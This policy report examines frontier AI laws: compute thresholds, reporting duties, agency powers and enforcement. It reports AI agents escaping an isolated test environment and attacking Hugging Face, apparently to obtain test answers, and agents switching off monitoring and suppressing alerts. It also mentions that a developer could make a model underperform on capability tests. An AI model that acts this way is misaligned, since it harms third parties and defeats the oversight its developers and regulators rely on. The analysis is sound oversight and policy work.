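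Measuring dangerous capabilities addresses the concern most directly, and the White House's voluntary review does this for hacking. But someone has to choose which models to test, and testing every small model would be impractical. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using compute to set a model's minimum tier and dangerous-capability tests to decide the boundary between the upper tiers. A low test score could not move a model below the tier set by its compute, so developers would have less incentive to make a model underperform on the tests.

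The EU's system is similar but more flexible, because the Commission can include a small model or exempt a large one that is weak. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer seeking an exemption has the burden of proof. The three state laws have no comparable provisions for exceptions.

### Who can change a threshold

| Rule | Who can change it | Can it go down as well as up? |
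|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Yes, by a new law |
| New York and Illinois laws | Apparently only their legislatures | Yes, by a new law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by amending its enforcement decree | Yes |
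| FRONTIER Act, July version | Federal officials | No, only up |
| June 2026 executive order | The NSA's director, who sets a secret threshold for hacking ability | Yes |

An official who can only raise a threshold can keep it near the leading models and exempt companies that fall behind. But the official cannot lower it if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turns out to be good at designing pathogens. Congress would have to pass another law, and companies might have released several more such models by then.

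Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold because they let a smaller run produce a dangerous model, while more efficient hardware can justify raising it because cheaper computing lets more companies cross it.

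The threshold remains 10^25, though France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

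### What would settle the dispute

Government testers could run the same tests on several dozen models whose training compute they know, covering help with pathogens, hacking and escape from human control. They would need to test each model with both a little and a lot of computing time, and repeat the tests every year with new models.

The most useful thing to measure would be the time between the first model reaching a dangerous level of capability and the first model reaching it with fewer than 10^26 training operations. A fixed threshold would give governments time to prepare if that delay was usually three years, but if it was six months, the threshold would be out of date before most agencies could finish writing a rule.

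The tests would also show how many models above the threshold were harmless. If 15 out of 20 were, a reporting law would cause some unnecessary paperwork, which might be acceptable. A law requiring approval before release would delay 15 useful models, so legislators would have good reason to set a higher threshold for approval or to use capability tests instead.

Officials already have some of the information they need. The European Commission receives compute estimates, and both the Commission and CAISI can test models. But California's transparency reports don't have to state a model's training compute. Requiring developers to give that number confidentially to the government's testers would add very little work, because developers already have to estimate it to know whether the law applies.

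## What the reports have shown and whether agencies can use them

Even if a threshold picked out the right models, reporting would do little good if developers left out important facts or if nobody in government could act on what they reported. There is little evidence on either point, because California's law has been in force for only eleven months and much of what developers file under it is confidential. The most informative case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. From the public record, officials appear to have learned about it mainly from press reports, the companies' publications and a subpoena.

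### What developers have published

Most leading Western developers have published a safety framework. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or at what level of capability they would pause development. SB 53 doesn't require either, so a company with a low score could still comply fully.

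The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and other universities, covers a wider range of subjects, including training data, computing power and how people use a model. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had changed its questions and added companies, so part of the fall may not reflect any change in companies' behaviour. The scores predate SB 53's entry into force, so they can serve as a baseline for judging the law.

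Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California allows this if the company publishes the change and a justification. Dropping a promise also makes compliance easier, so a high compliance rate could hide falling standards.

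Nobody outside government can calculate that rate. California has no register of large frontier developers, so outsiders can't be sure which companies should have published a framework. New York's list of registered companies will help from 2027. In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and must publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce a systemic risk.

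In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53.

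This episode supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. An outside group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did only because both documents were public. But because OpenAI had written the promise itself, it could answer the accusation by explaining what it had meant.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off their usual safety filters and put them in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

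| Date in 2026 | Who learned or did what |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has stopped the intrusion, announces it without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
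| 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, alongside outside reviews |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues |

OpenAI's technical report gives the July dates for the compromise and the company's response. According to the report, OpenAI did not notice the compromise until eight days after it began, three days after the victim had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

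OpenAI and California disagree about how the company found out. OpenAI wrote in its statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, it became aware of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The two versions may describe different moments. According to OpenAI's report, the company noticed something odd on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day about a security matter, and then concluded that its agents were responsible. A legal deadline that runs from "discovery" could start at either point.

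It is also unclear when officials first knew. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the police could not have learned from that report whose agents were involved. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not give a date. The fifteen attorneys general cited news articles and Hugging Face's interim report as their evidence in an August letter released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

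The early accounts were also incomplete. People first believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Five weeks later, the evaluator METR found that about 700 had carried it out and about 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board. Sources still differ on how long the attack lasted. The Examiner says six days and California says about two and a half, perhaps because they count different activity.

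Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. The damage was therefore modest, but OpenAI needed outside investigators and more than a month to describe an event on its own computers. A short statement filed on a government form within days would have been closer to the first account than to the last. Early reports can still be useful as warnings if the agency expects to correct them.

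### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in force at the time. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only type of incident in METR's summary of the law that might apply is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls.

KQED concludes that the law did not require a report, partly because it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls the answer "far from clear", and its caution seems right. The exclusion covers a test designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking inside a closed environment. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the state could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The state would then have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk,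 and OpenAI could reply that agents looking for test answers were not close to causing a catastrophe.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Was a report required? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Doubtful, and it depends on the deception clause |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No, both start on 1 January 2027 | Doubtful even if they had been in force |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August | Disputed, because the incident happened during a test |
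| July FRONTIER Act | No, its sponsors introduced it on 23 July | Probably, as a loss of control |

If SB 53 applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it filed anything with California's Office of Emergency Services, and the office could not have released such a report in response to a public records request.

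Data breach laws did not fill the gap. They generally require a hacked company to warn the people whose personal information was exposed. Here, that duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, which knew far less about the agents than OpenAI did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has called for mandatory disclosure, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

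*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California in August for a stronger law that would require monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. California might avoid this by applying the requirement only to frontier developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, rather than to all of them. But a start-up's agents could also break into another company, so the state would have to choose between fairer competition and fuller coverage.

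### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public by promising strict controls. The complaint relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices.

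California's complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports the specific allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If a court found this to be true, the finding would matter beyond this case because SB 53 makes a company's published safety framework enforceable.

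OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting law, since SB 53 doesn't require a company to report an escape just because it happened. Some of the incidents may also have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach.

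The California Attorney General's complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Responding to the suit in general, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had been open about the incident and had worked constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

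The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But in cases about misleading statements, California courts can count violations by the number of people misled. If a million customers were misled, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant, though a judge would probably set a much lower penalty. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models may be a bigger threat to the company than the penalties.

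### What the agencies can do

California's office must also let the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have told it about the attack even if OpenAI had no duty to report it. The office can pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies.

The other agencies have quite different powers.

| Agency | What it does with reports | What it can demand |
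|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under agreements and advises other agencies; no law requires developers to report to it | Whatever developers agree to provide |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reviews them, refers them and publishes a yearly summary | The filings SB 53 lists; the attorney general can issue subpoenas |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Publishes a list of developers and, from 2028, a yearly summary | The filings in the act, and more by regulation |
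| Illinois's emergency management agency | Publishes a yearly summary from 2029; the attorney general also gets incident reports | The filings SB 315 lists |
| EU AI Office | Analyses them and can open an investigation | Documents, information and access to models, with fines for refusal |

Only the AI Office can receive a worrying report, demand the evidence behind it, test the model and start a process that can end in a recall. In California, different people receive reports and demand evidence, and SB 53 gives nobody a specific power to test models or start a recall process. New York's office can ask additional questions after an incident, but the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the state's law covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York.

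Staff and money will probably limit these agencies more than their legal powers will. The AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for earthquakes, floods and wildfires, and there seems to be no published figure for how many of its staff understand frontier models. New York's funding is more secure because large developers will pay for its scheme.

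The present workload is light. Six large developers sending a risk summary every three months would produce 24 a year for each state. A broader law could require a report for every loss of control. If five companies each had 80 a year, the agency would receive 400 reports. At two weeks per report, examining them would take 800 weeks, the work of about 17 full-time analysts. Without those analysts, the agency would have to store most of the reports unread. Legislators who widen the definition of an incident therefore need to provide staff or let the agency automatically sort minor incidents from serious ones.

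### Money and subpoenas in the FRONTIER Act

Critics of the July FRONTIER Act complained that it gave its new regulator no money and no subpoena power. The complaint about money is largely fair, though it applies to most bills that create a federal office, because Congress normally funds such offices through a separate spending law. The bill included a fee for large developers, but only to cover the cost of the registry. The Under Secretary would have needed other money to license verifiers, read their reports and defend emergency orders at hearings. The licensing rules were due within 180 days of enactment, so the deadline could have passed before that money arrived.

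The lack of subpoena power matters less for the very largest developers, as long as they have verifiers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and a company that refused to give the verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day. This is a stronger tool than Bonta's subpoena, because an official who receives only blog posts in response to a subpoena has to ask a court to enforce it.

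But in the earlier example, the largest developers would not have needed a verifier until October 2028, and smaller developers would never have needed one. If an incident like the one in July had happened in 2027, the Under Secretary would have received a report within 72 hours but would have had no obvious way to compel answers to further questions. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that lets the Under Secretary demand records about a reported incident, with the same daily fine for refusing. The demand should cover only that incident, to avoid the problems that made the open-ended questions in the 2024 BIS proposal vulnerable.

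### The danger of a stolen archive

Reports that an agency never reads can still do harm if they are stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the system American public companies use to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used unpublished earnings statements from it to make more than $4 million. The system was valuable to hackers because it held information from many companies before the public saw it, and an archive of AI incident reports would attract them for the same reason.

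A company's summary of its internal risks might explain which controls failed and how long the company took to notice. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect these summaries from intruders and to limit access to staff who need them. But *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, alleges that an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

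An agency can make theft less damaging while still collecting reports. It could keep the filings on computers with no internet connection, store the technical details separately from the company's name, and delete those details once the company has fixed the flaw. The short incident forms that the state laws require would then reveal little to a thief. Filings about an unfixed flaw are much more sensitive, so the agency could read those at the company. Sharing reports between states helps officials notice patterns but creates more copies to protect. Each state should therefore share an incident's type and date by default, and the details only when another state needs them.

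### When nobody reports anything

California's first yearly summary could truthfully list no critical safety incidents for 2026, despite more than 80 escapes. If the Hugging Face attack and the other losses of control at OpenAI fell outside the legal definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI had nothing to report. Readers could easily take the official total of zero as a sign that nothing serious had happened.

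Even under a broader definition, a company that files no reports could have controls that worked, or it could have failed to disclose incidents or to notice them. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures by July, and that the others' silence doesn't show they had none. The nonprofits' complaint cites reports that several companies were investigating thousands of possible incidents. Many of those may be false alarms, but the number makes it less likely that companies across the industry are silent because their controls worked.

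A company may also fail to report an incident because it does not know about it. OpenAI did not notice for days that its agents were attacking another company. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A company that relies on such alerts could honestly report no incidents after its agents had disabled them.

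| Why a company reports nothing | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Its controls worked | It catches nearly every simulated escape in surprise tests, and outsiders report no incidents |
| It kept quiet | Its logs, staff or messages show incidents that it knew about |
| It did not notice | It misses simulated escapes, or outsiders report incidents missing from its logs |

Regulators could collect most of this evidence. They could require each developer to report every quarter how many incidents it found, even if it found none, and penalize developers that lie. Each developer would also report how many hours its agents ran and what share of those hours it monitored, because ten escapes in a million hours is a much lower rate than ten in a thousand. An outside tester could stage harmless escapes without warning the monitoring team and count how many the team caught.

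Reports from victims would allow a further check, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents in its own logs, outsiders report 20 caused by its agents, and 10 appear on both lists. The company caught half of those that outsiders saw. If it caught half of all incidents, the total is:

40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 30 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But noisy attacks are easier for everyone to notice, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would also miss escapes that never touched anyone else's computers. Officials would therefore also need the surprise tests and a simple way for victims to report an attack, even when they don't know whose agent carried it out.
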